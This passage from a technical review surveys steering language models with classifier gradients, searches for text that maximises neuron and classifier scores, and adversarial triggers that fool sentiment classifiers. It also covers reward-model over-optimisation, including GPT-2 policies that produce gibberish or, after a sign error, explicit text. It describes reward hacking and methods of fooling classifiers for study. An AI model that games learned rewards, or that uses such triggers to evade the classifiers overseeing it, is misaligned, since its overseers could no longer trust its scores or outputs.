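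The steering may have worked partly by turning other subjects into reviews. The positive text about chicken reads like a restaurant review. In another example, the opening "The food is awful" led to an enthusiastic recommendation of a rock musical, which is much closer to the classifier's training data than to the opening. These are selected examples, and the study did not count how often the subject changed. The classifier could shift sentiment on a new subject while mainly recognising the style of an enthusiastic reviewer.

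The team also trained a classifier on toxic online comments and moved against its gradient to make GPT-2 less toxic. With openings that other researchers had designed to provoke racist text, or that the team generated with those researchers' code, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary openings that named ethnic or religious groups, it fell from 15 of 150 texts to 10, and the change was not statistically significant for any of the three openings. The reported results do not include fluency, which matters because meaningless text is usually not toxic.

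### The same method in conversation

Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied the method to DialoGPT, a model trained on 147 million Reddit dialogues. They steered its replies towards positive or negative sentiment, questions and three news topics, and always kept the best of ten replies.

The sentiment classifier was not very accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77.7 out of 100 on its training data but only 47.0 on new sentences, compared with 55.5 for the best published system. The SST-5 dataset has five classes, and telling "positive" from "very positive" is hard. Steering still made replies match the request significantly more often, as judged by annotators and averaged over all the targets, so a classifier's gradient can be useful even when the classifier often picks the wrong class.

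The classifiers used for steering accepted 73.3% of the steered replies, while external classifiers trained on other data accepted 49.5%. Some of this gap probably arose because the method raised the steering classifiers' scores on some replies without making those replies acceptable to other classifiers. The external classifiers also made mistakes, so the gap does not measure that effect alone.

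Annotators found no significant difference between the methods in how human the replies seemed. This is weak evidence that steering did no harm, because the test was not very sensitive. Even replies written by people beat the models' only by a small margin, and annotators often chose "both". The limit was clearer in automatic scores for different settings, where replies lost fluency once both the step size and the number of steps passed a certain threshold. The range of settings that worked was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones. DialoGPT's replies were positive by default, probably because its developers had filtered toxic replies out of the training data.

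Steering took 148.5 seconds per token, far too slow for conversation. Madotto and colleagues therefore used steered replies to train adapters, small networks inserted after each layer of DialoGPT. With an adapter, generating a token took 0.123 seconds, and annotators judged that the replies matched the requested attribute better than steered replies did. The replies used a narrow vocabulary, such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" for negative sentiment, and sometimes repeated words, as in "so so bad".

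*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) adapted the method to rewrite existing texts, for example to turn a negative review into a positive one. The adapted method changes the last hidden states of BART, a model trained to reconstruct its input, in about 100 gradient steps. Because the unmodified model would copy the review, the KL penalty preserves the review's content as well as fluency. The paper's own examples are not entirely fluent. When asked to add a place name to a comment about renting bad videos with friends, the system wrote "Me have a group of lads in Brisbane".

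### Nonlinear classifiers on newer models

More recent work has used classifier gradients to steer larger models towards properties that are harder to define than sentiment. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) steered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters towards six conversational tones and ten debate styles. Their method, K-Steering, uses a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units to classify the hidden state at a chosen layer. It then changes that hidden state directly, along the gradient that raises the raw scores of the wanted classes and lowers those of the unwanted ones.

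K-Steering has no KL penalty and does not mix in the original model's predictions. The raw scores it uses also have no upper limit, whereas ln p cannot exceed 0. The classifier is trained only on the last token of each text, but the method uses its gradient at every token, so many of the hidden states it scores are unlike those in its training data. The step size is therefore the main protection against nonsensical text.

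To set the step size, Oozeer and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate the coherence of 20 steered texts from 0 to 100. If more than one text scored below a threshold, they tried a smaller step; otherwise, they tried a larger one. After 12 rounds, they kept the largest step that had passed. The thresholds were between 30 and 60. The instructions to GPT-4o mini describe a score of 50 as a confused, rambling answer, so rambling text can pass when the threshold is 50 or less.

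With one target class and a single gradient step, K-Steering raised the probability that a second classifier gave the target class by 17 to 56 percentage points. Steering with the difference in means raised it by 2 to 43 points. The second classifier was trained on separate examples, but it also used the model's hidden states, taken from the final layer, so steering could raise its score even if the text hardly changed.

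Oozeer and colleagues checked this classifier by asking GPT-4o mini to judge texts from the cases where the classifier's scores for the two methods differed most. GPT-4o mini agreed with the classifier about which method was better in 10 of 15 cases. Coin tosses would agree at least that often 15% of the time, and agreement should have been easiest in these cases. For debate styles in Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier's average gain was 56 points with K-Steering and 2 points with the difference in means, but GPT-4o mini rated the two methods' texts at 0.37 and 0.38 in the case chosen for the check.

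The advantage also disappeared when the researchers steered at every layer of the Llama model and tuned each method's step size. On six pairs of debate styles, a combined rating of success, strength and coherence averaged 0.75 for K-Steering and 0.78 for the difference in means. So a nonlinear gradient is not clearly better at changing the text, at least on this small set.

The text can break down suddenly as gradient steps are added. In one experiment, the prompt asked for an argument that takes the opposing view to absurd extremes, while the steering pushed towards arguments from evidence. GPT-4o mini's rating of the steering's strength, out of 5, rose from 1.8 after one step to 4.0 after eight, then fell to 3.4 after nine and 0.6 after ten. The printed examples at ten steps are mostly fragments such as "I'd" and "I'll". Even at eight steps, the examples open with general remarks about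 the question's complexity and offer little evidence. The best step size ranged from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27, so a step size that is safe at one layer may have no useful effect or ruin the text at another.

For removing a style, Oozeer and colleagues tried a method without a step size. If v is the gradient of the unwanted class's score, it replaces the hidden state a with

a − 2 (a·v / v·v) v,

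which reverses the component along v and keeps the length of a the same. In GPT-4o mini's ratings, this did better than removing the difference in means for six of the ten debate styles, but it did not do better for any of the six tones.

### Tests that miss incoherence

K-Steering did not change Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge test, which stayed at 57.3%, but such results are poor evidence that a model still writes coherently. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards and away from several personas and found that coherence could break down in ways that tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict. Perplexity only partly reflected the loss of coherence, and a test of instruction-following did not detect its early stages. Perplexity had failed in a similar way for GPT-2 in 2019.

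Jin and colleagues list K-Steering in their comparison of newer steering methods but do not score it on AxBench. They tested three older methods at increasing strengths on Gemma-2-9B, and the performance of all three collapsed when the steering became too strong.

A fixed steering strength can be too weak for one input and too strong for another. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adjusts the strength according to how far each input lies within the distribution of known hidden states. The paper reports accurate control without a collapse in coherence.

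Steering with a classifier's gradient can also fail without producing nonsense. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a classifier that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct, and tried seven ways of steering towards correct answers. One followed the gradient of a classifier's score, and others used its weight vector or the difference in means. None consistently changed how often the model answered new questions correctly, although the tests were small.

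## What text comes out of a search for the highest score?

A search for the highest-scoring text usually produces a string of words or fragments that each raise the score, with little grammar to connect them. A penalty on improbable text keeps the result closer to ordinary language but lowers the score. The score cannot rise as far as it can with steering, because the hidden states come from actual text.

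### Why text is hard to optimise

Gradient ascent works on numbers that can change by small amounts, such as the coordinates of a hidden state or the brightness of a pixel. Text is made of separate tokens, and no token lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "great". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens, which is too many for any program to try in search of the highest score.

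One way to search for high-scoring text is to apply gradient ascent to the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up first, and then replace each one with the nearest real word's embedding. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* and found that the optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest word's embedding. Replacing them therefore changes them a lot, which can undo most of the increase in score.

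### Mixing tokens and swapping tokens

One way to stay closer to real tokens is to give the model a weighted average of all the token embeddings at each position. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and gradient ascent changes the weights instead of the embeddings. The best average may still combine many tokens, so the program gradually sharpens it. If q is the list of weights, the model receives an average with the weights

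p = softmax((ln q + g) / τ),

where softmax exponentiates each number and rescales the results to add up to 1. The random noise g makes the search try different tokens, and the temperature τ controls the sharpness. Without noise, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at τ = 1 but become 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. Lowering τ step by step therefore forces the program to settle on one token. Researchers call this the Gumbel-softmax trick, after the distribution of the noise.

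The other approach uses real tokens throughout and replaces them one at a time. If a token has embedding e and a candidate replacement has embedding e′, the gradient of the score s gives an estimate of the change:

(e′ − e) · ∇s.

For example, if the replacement changes a two-coordinate embedding by (0.7, 0.3) and the gradient is (3, −1), the estimated gain is 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8. The program can rank the whole vocabulary this way without running the model on every candidate. But the estimate is reliable only if the score changes roughly linearly between the two embeddings, which may be far apart. Programs therefore usually run the model on the candidates with the highest estimated gains and keep the one that scores highest.

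### From recurrent networks to BERT

Poerner and colleagues tested the first approach on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One of its two recurrent networks predicted the next word of a caption, and the other predicted features of the image. They searched for five-word texts that maximised individual output units or the average of a group of hidden units. The Gumbel-softmax search found higher values than the best five-word sequences in the captions produced, but simpler methods, including ascent on the embeddings, did not.

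For a unit that responded to food, the highest-scoring sequence in the captions was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", which reached 64.5. The maximised texts for the image network seldom contained words such as "a" or "and", but some of those for the next-word network did. To maximise the prediction of "umbrella", the search produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an", in which only the last two words form a phrase. Grammar appeared only just before the predicted word, where the score depended on it.

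Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same method to BERT, a much larger network. They started the search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. In a successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 and the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. In many other runs, the search failed to regain the original sentence's activation.

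To find out why, Bäuerle and Wexler let the search change a single word and compared the result with the activation for every word in the vocabulary. In one sentence, "hands" gave the highest activation, but the search had reduced its weight early on, while the input was still a mixture of many tokens. It could not raise that weight again later and ended up choosing among word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the closest embeddings, so small changes to nearby embeddings would have done little to guide the search towards "for".

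The search worked better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to reproduce a sentence's hidden states across a whole layer. It recovered many of the original words, especially from early layers, and sometimes replaced others with related ones, such as "venues" for "sites". They then trained linear classifiers to separate hidden states for "he" and "she", moved a pronoun's hidden state along the resulting direction, and searched for a matching sentence. In one case "her" also changed to "his" elsewhere in the sentence, although they had not altered the hidden state at that word. The results were not reliably reproducible. These searches had a much more specific target than a high score, since most of the hidden states still came from a real sentence.

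### Inputs that match no word

The Gumbel-softmax trick forces the search to end on real words. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) removed this requirement to see how strongly BERT's neurons could activate. They maximised 924 neurons separately, using a single input position whose embedding could be any combination of token embeddings. The average activation was 42.5, compared with 1.28 for each neuron's best real word.

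The optimised embeddings did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, about the same as for many pairs of unrelated words. In the same space, "sofa" has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most, so replacing the optimised embedding with that word would have misrepresented what the neuron responds to.

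Baeumel and colleagues next maximised the average activation of groups of neurons. They chose one group for each of 100 target words, picking the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum.

| Neurons maximised together | Optimised input's activation, as a multiple of a real word's | Cases where the target was the nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | no target word |
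| 10 | 8.3 | 0% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 48% |
| 250 | 1.9 | 67% |
| 450 | 1.7 | 65% |

They conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but that groups of 250 to 450 may. They also acknowledge that adversarial inputs could explain the single-neuron result, and that choosing the groups from the words' own activations may seem circular.

That choice makes the experiment more relevant to classifiers. The average of 250 neurons is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the objective was no more complicated than before, but its direction now reflected how a real word activates the network. This suggests that maximising a score along a direction taken from real examples may produce recognisable text more often than using an arbitrary direction, although the experiment used single words and no trained classifier.

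### The price of fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, returned to swapping tokens and added a penalty for improbable text. For a text t of n tokens, their program maximises

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −ln p(next token | tokens before it).

Here f is the quantity of interest, such as a neuron's activation, and the sum divided by n is the text's cross-entropy under a language model. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts relative to f. If f is the log-odds given by an accurate classifier, this objective resembles the combination of p(positive | text) and p(text) in Bayes' rule, except that log-odds have no upper limit.

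The best λ depends on the scale of f, so the program keeps eight texts and optimises each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each text by replacing the token at a random position with one of the 512 most promising alternatives. It then keeps the best variant for each λ. The program tests about 77,000 texts over 300 rounds, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

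Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B to measure both the quantity of interest, f, and the text's fluency. In one experiment, they searched for 12-token texts after which the model would predict "dog", and banned any text containing that word. Here f was the logit (the model's raw score) for "dog" minus that of the most likely alternative.

| Logit difference | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
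| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 3.59 | 341 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| 4.57 | 6,718 | canine not running … shown standing1. … |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | canine reading Bh triv … |

In the first text, another word is about five times as probable as "dog". In the third, "dog" is about 26 times as probable as the next candidate, and in the last about 100 times. Early gains in the logit difference came with smaller increases in cross-entropy than later ones. Between the first and third texts, the logit difference rose by 4.8 and the cross-entropy by 1.1. From the fourth text to the last, the logit difference rose by only 1.0 and the cross-entropy by 4.0. Among these texts, the second is best under the objective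 at λ = 10, the third at λ = 1, the fifth at λ = 0.1 and the last with no penalty.

Even the first text is not typical prose. In the Pile, a large collection of text used to train Pythia, 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. The standard deviation is 1.1, so a passage two standard deviations above the average has a perplexity of about 365. The fourth text is just below that, although few readers would call it a sentence. This is a lenient test of fluency, because short passages cut from the middle of documents are often hard to predict.

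### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on one neuron in the tenth layer. Its strongest activations came from phrases that introduce examples, including "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found combinations that people rarely write, such as "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", as well as misspellings such as "Exsample".

The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. Ordinary text usually contains only one of them, so even a large collection might not reveal this. The highest activation, 10.2, came from a text with a cross-entropy of 8.2, far outside the normal range. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search found activations 1 to 1.5 units above the highest from passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. Searching for the maximum can reveal how a score combines cues, even though the resulting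 text is unnatural.

The highest-scoring text also doesn't always show how the neuron usually behaves. Many prompts unrelated to examples activated it at levels below about 5. The best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting text, so failure to find a high-scoring text is weak evidence that none exists. Thompson and colleagues attribute this variation to the search getting stuck. For example, if an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may make the text worse, even if replacing both would improve it.

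Their last experiment comes closest to maximising the score of a linear classifier. They chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers and maximised the component of the normalised hidden state along each one. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the search found texts that scored higher than the best passages in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they excluded improbable texts by requiring a cross-entropy below 6, the passages from the Pile scored slightly higher.

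### Searches against sentiment classifiers

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, searched for texts that maximised a sentiment classifier's confidence. The classifier was a recurrent network that read Stanford Sentiment Treebank reviews in both directions. The search started from "the" repeated several times and replaced tokens using the gradient. One result for the positive class was "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion". One for the negative class began "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived ill-fitting". A reader can recognise the intended sentiment, but neither text describes a film.

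Singla and colleagues compared the words with the training data using pointwise mutual information,

ln [p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class))],

which is high when a word occurs in a class more often than chance would predict. Some words from the maximised texts, such as "beautifully" and "dull", were above the 99.9th percentile for their class. The average word was only at the 74th percentile for positive texts and the 78th for negative ones, so word frequencies explain part of the result but not all of it.

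The same search produced unreadable text when the label depended on the relation between two sentences. For a classifier that detects whether one sentence contradicts another, one maximised sentence was "zucchini restrooms swimming golds weekday rock 4 seven named dart". A paraphrase classifier confidently accepted pairs with no words or topic in common. Sentiment is an easier case because single words can express it. Maximising the score of a classifier that only counted praise words would also produce readable praise words, so their presence does not prove that a classifier understands reviews.

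In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had asked a harder question: whether a short phrase could change the classifier's answer when placed before any review. Their program minimises

the average over reviews of L(target label, classifier(phrase + review)),

where L is the cross-entropy loss. They excluded a list of sentiment words, since adding "amazing" to a negative review could really change its sentiment. With "zoning tapping fiennes" at the start, the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. With "comedy comedy blutarsky", its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 86.6% to 23.6%. The effect grew with length. For positive reviews, accuracy was 46% after one added word and 13% after ten.

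This classifier used fixed word vectors, but Wallace and colleagues also attacked one that used ELMo, a pretrained language model whose hidden states depend on context. Adding a meaningless four-character string to positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding another such string to negative reviews reduced it from 90.1% to 52.2%. Pretrained hidden states did not prevent the failure, although the classifier that used them was a recurrent network rather than a linear probe.

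Singla and colleagues later found similar phrases without using any real reviews, by optimising against the texts that their first search had produced. Their phrase for positive reviews, "useless endurance useless", lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 9.6%. They had tried to exclude sentiment words, but "useless" is plainly negative, so this result does not show that a neutral phrase can cause such a drop. Their phrase for negative reviews, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 8.1% and is more convincing evidence.

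Some triggers exploit cues in the training data. Wallace and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When they added "nobody" to the second sentence of pairs where it followed from the first, one classifier labelled 99.4% of them as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data. Adding "tv", another strongly associated word, reduced accuracy to 1.45%, even though it doesn't contradict anything, as "nobody" arguably does. People could have found these triggers by counting words, without a search.

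### How far the neuron results carry over

A linear classifier's score and a neuron's input are both weighted sums, so the same search methods apply to both. In the sentiment experiments, as with the "example" neuron, the highest-scoring texts pack together cues that ordinary text spreads out. Sentiment cues are often familiar words, while a neuron or a random direction may respond to a mixture that nobody can interpret.

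None of these experiments maximised the score of a linear sentiment classifier trained on the hidden states of a recent language model. Such a classifier would probably give praise words high scores, but if it were trained on only a few dozen reviews, its direction would also have a large random component. Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that a search can exploit such a component with improbable text. The search might therefore produce praise mixed with irrelevant fragments.

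### Fluent text can still be wrong

A fluency constraint makes the text easier to read but does not ensure that the classifier is right about it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses a text generator to find more natural triggers. The generator turns a random vector into a phrase, and the program adjusts that vector by following the classifier's gradient. The program keeps the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point because the generator produces poor text from vectors unlike those in its training. It repeats the search from 256 starting points, then selects a phrase using both the classifier's accuracy and the phrase's cross-entropy under GPT-2.

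The table gives the classifier's accuracy when an eight-word phrase precedes each Treebank review. The last column shows how Wallace and colleagues' method affects the same classifier.

| Reviews | No phrase | More natural phrase | Accuracy with natural phrase | Accuracy with Wallace and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.0% | "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" | 27.0% | 15.5% |
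| Negative | 82.6% | "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The constraint reduced the attack's strength only slightly. When people compared phrases from the two methods, they judged the new ones more natural 78% of the time. When the phrases were attached to reviews, people judged 44% of the texts with new phrases natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered reviews. The new phrases were also harder to detect with simple checks. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur an average of 14 times in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews.

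The phrases also affected other classifiers. Phrases found for Song and colleagues' recurrent network lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Phrases found with Treebank reviews lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on IMDB reviews by 29 and 18 points. This suggests that the phrases used cues that several classifiers had learned, not just one classifier's sampling error, so checking whether the classifiers agreed would not have exposed them.

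A search can raise the score and meet the literal terms of a task without doing what was intended. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested programs on rewriting one sentence of a short story so that a language model would predict a different word later on. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target was for experts to find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". Thompson and colleagues' method inserted a sentence about shingles, fever and headaches, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. In a story about a hike, the method made a sensible change. It wrote that the hiker "chose unsuitable gear", which made the model more likely to predict an injury.

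Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and people's ratings of fluency on a sample of these texts. Perplexity had been a poor guide to the fluency of steered GPT-2 text, probably because the steered texts were more alike and sometimes repetitive, whereas searches over tokens produce everything from sentences to jumbles, which are easy to tell apart. Graham and colleagues accepted texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, setting the lower limit to exclude repetitive texts. The upper limit corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, which is high enough to admit very strange text.

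They also tried to stop the search from getting stuck. In one version, a language model periodically rewrites the current texts, and the search continues from the rewrites. Another version keeps the tokens that contribute most to the score, and a second model fills in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, and Graham and colleagues report a better trade-off between score and fluency than with the original method.

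### What optimised prompts consist of

Nonsensical prompts have some structure. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for prompts that made a model produce nearly the same continuations as a given ordinary prompt, using KL divergence to measure the difference. They used 17 open models and a small model they had trained on children's stories, with whole words as its tokens to make the results easier to read.

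For the story sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a prompt that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and also ends in a full stop. Removing that full stop increased the KL divergence by 16.2, while removing the next most important token, "Bee", increased it by 2.8. Across the models, one or a few tokens typically had most of the influence. Nouns were the most common type of token overall, but punctuation was the most common among the single most influential tokens. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern, so the models seem to process optimised and ordinary prompts in partly similar ways.

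Optimised prompts differ more clearly from ordinary text in their vocabulary. Ordinary text uses a few words very often, while optimised prompts use tokens more evenly. Melamed and colleagues measured this by dividing entropy by its maximum, a ratio that equals 1 if every token is equally common. It was 0.90 for the optimised story prompts and 0.71 for the originals. For Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.93 and 0.80. Optimised prompts also used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have learned less about such tokens, which may give them stronger effects during the search. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the vocabulary is rare, so a search that does not reward common words will mostly pick rare ones.

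The two kinds of prompt also produced different hidden states, even though the model's continuations were similar. Logistic regression on a small number of coordinates at the last token distinguished them with high accuracy. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at distinguishing ordinary prompts from one another or from random ones. A separate classifier of this kind could flag high-scoring text as unnatural. But if a search included that classifier's output in its objective, it might find unnatural text that the classifier doesn't flag.

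### Small edits and sparse autoencoders

A search does not have to replace the whole text to change what a classifier reads. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed or added a single token and examined the effect on a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a hidden state h into a longer list of features,

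z = φ(Wh + b),

where φ sets most of the values to zero. Researchers then give the remaining features labels such as "sports" or "legal language". Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two texts' active features, using Gemma and Llama models and datasets that included Treebank reviews.

In the main experiment, one well-chosen token left only 20 to 30% of the original features in place. When the goal was to imitate an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. More than 60% of the individual features selected could be switched on this way, and about 90% could be switched off. Features that were inactive in the original text and had no link to the target text almost never switched on, probably because many of them never activate for any input.

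Some of this fragility appears even without a deliberate search. Replacing one word with a synonym chosen by GPT-4.1 mini reduced the overlap to 66–73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. One likely reason is that φ applies a cut-off, so a small change in the hidden state can push a feature from just above it to just below. A linear classifier's score has no cut-off, so a small change in the hidden state alters it only slightly.

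Li and colleagues checked whether the edits had also changed the language model's own hidden states. They trained a linear classifier on those states to recognise positive reviews with at least 90% accuracy, then applied it to the edited texts. The share of positive reviews it missed rose by 4.5 percentage points for Gemma2-2B, 1.5 for Gemma2-9B and 2.3 for Llama3-8B. The sentiment was therefore still easy to read from the hidden states after the autoencoder's features had changed. This does not show that the linear classifier is hard to fool, because the search was designed to change the autoencoder's features and did not use the classifier's score.

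## What happens when a model is trained to raise a learned score?

Training a model to raise a learned score changes its weights so that it normally writes high-scoring text, whereas a search has to start again for each text. The trained model's text usually improves at first and then gets worse, even though its score keeps rising. Limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour prevents the worst results.

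In most of this research, the score comes from a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict which texts people prefer. Some recent studies instead use a classifier trained on hidden states.

### From a probe to a reward model

A language model ends with an output layer that turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model has a smaller output layer that produces a single number. As *reward-lens* (2026) points out, this layer has one weight vector, so the reward is

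r = w·h + b,

the same formula as a linear probe's score.

Training a probe adjusts only w and b, while training a reward model usually also adjusts the underlying language model, so h changes along with w. The reward model can learn features that the original model lacked, but it also has far more ways to fit the same labels. This extra training may not always be necessary. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites an experiment in which a linear probe on hidden states predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes some recent reward models that have no linear output layer and generate their judgements as text.

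The labels are usually comparisons, because people find it hard to rate texts consistently on a numerical scale. For two texts y and y′, the standard model of a person's choice is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so b cancels out.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the writing model, called the policy, produces texts, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring texts more probable.

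### GPT-2 trained to write happy stories

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive way. The passages had 32 to 64 tokens, and the model added 24 more. Paid labellers saw four continuations of each passage and chose the most positive and happy one.

The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a random linear layer on its final hidden state, which has 1,280 numbers. For a passage with continuations y₁ to y₄, of which a labeller chose y_c, the loss was

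−ln [exp(r(y_c)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y₄)))].

The writing model and the reward model both began as GPT-2 but remained separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine them but could not train a single network on both tasks without overfitting to the labels, because reinforcement learning used two million texts while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels.

To keep the text natural, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

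R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the original model's probability. The average of log(π/ρ) over texts from π is the KL divergence. Suppose the original model gives a jumble of praise words a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the trained model writes it half the time. The logarithm is then about 68, so with β = 0.1 the jumble loses 6.8 points of reward. Rewards were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary continuations.

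The model that maximises this penalised reward is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

As in Bayes' rule, the ordinary language model's probability for a text is multiplied by a factor that depends on its score.

For sentiment, the program adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The trained model was therefore typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the original to write its own continuations. Over 24 tokens, this averages only a factor of about 1.5 per token.

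In a separate test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty, using as the reward a small classifier's log-odds that a text was positive. The classifier had been trained on Amazon reviews. For three unrelated passages, the model wrote the same continuation, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. Rewarding the model for more varied output produced different gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly".

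When a model was trained with the penalty on 5,000 human choices, a majority of three labellers preferred it to the original model 88% of the time on 1,024 new passages. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained with a KL penalty and the Amazon classifier, which had learned from product reviews rather than human judgements of stories. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference (52% to 48%).

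A sentiment classifier can be trained with only a few dozen labels, but ranking four continuations of the same passage is harder. Two labellers chose the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. The people who judged the final models came from the same company as those who supplied the training labels, so they may have shared judging habits. Dathathri and colleagues' annotators, who read continuations of other openings, rarely rated text from a model trained this way as positive.

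A programming error showed that the penalty keeps the model's text fluent whatever the goal. The error reversed the reward, but training still favoured natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon responded to every prompt with fluent text of that kind.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the higher-scoring text as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then maximised a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

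They maximised the score in two ways, by ranking n texts (best-of-n) and by reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The average gold score R fitted a different curve for each method:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

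The score R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is 0 for the original model. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes the later loss. Both are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). The following table uses invented coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

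| Texts ranked (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, ranking more than about 150 texts would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the real curve based on experiments with up to 1,000 texts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

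In reinforcement learning, the gold score R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β but almost the same α. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold score from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 to 20. A somewhat better reward model can therefore allow much more training before the gold score starts to fall.

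Individual cases are less regular than the averages. When the question was what is full of holes but still holds water, ranking with a 12-million-parameter proxy gave these results:

| Texts ranked | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
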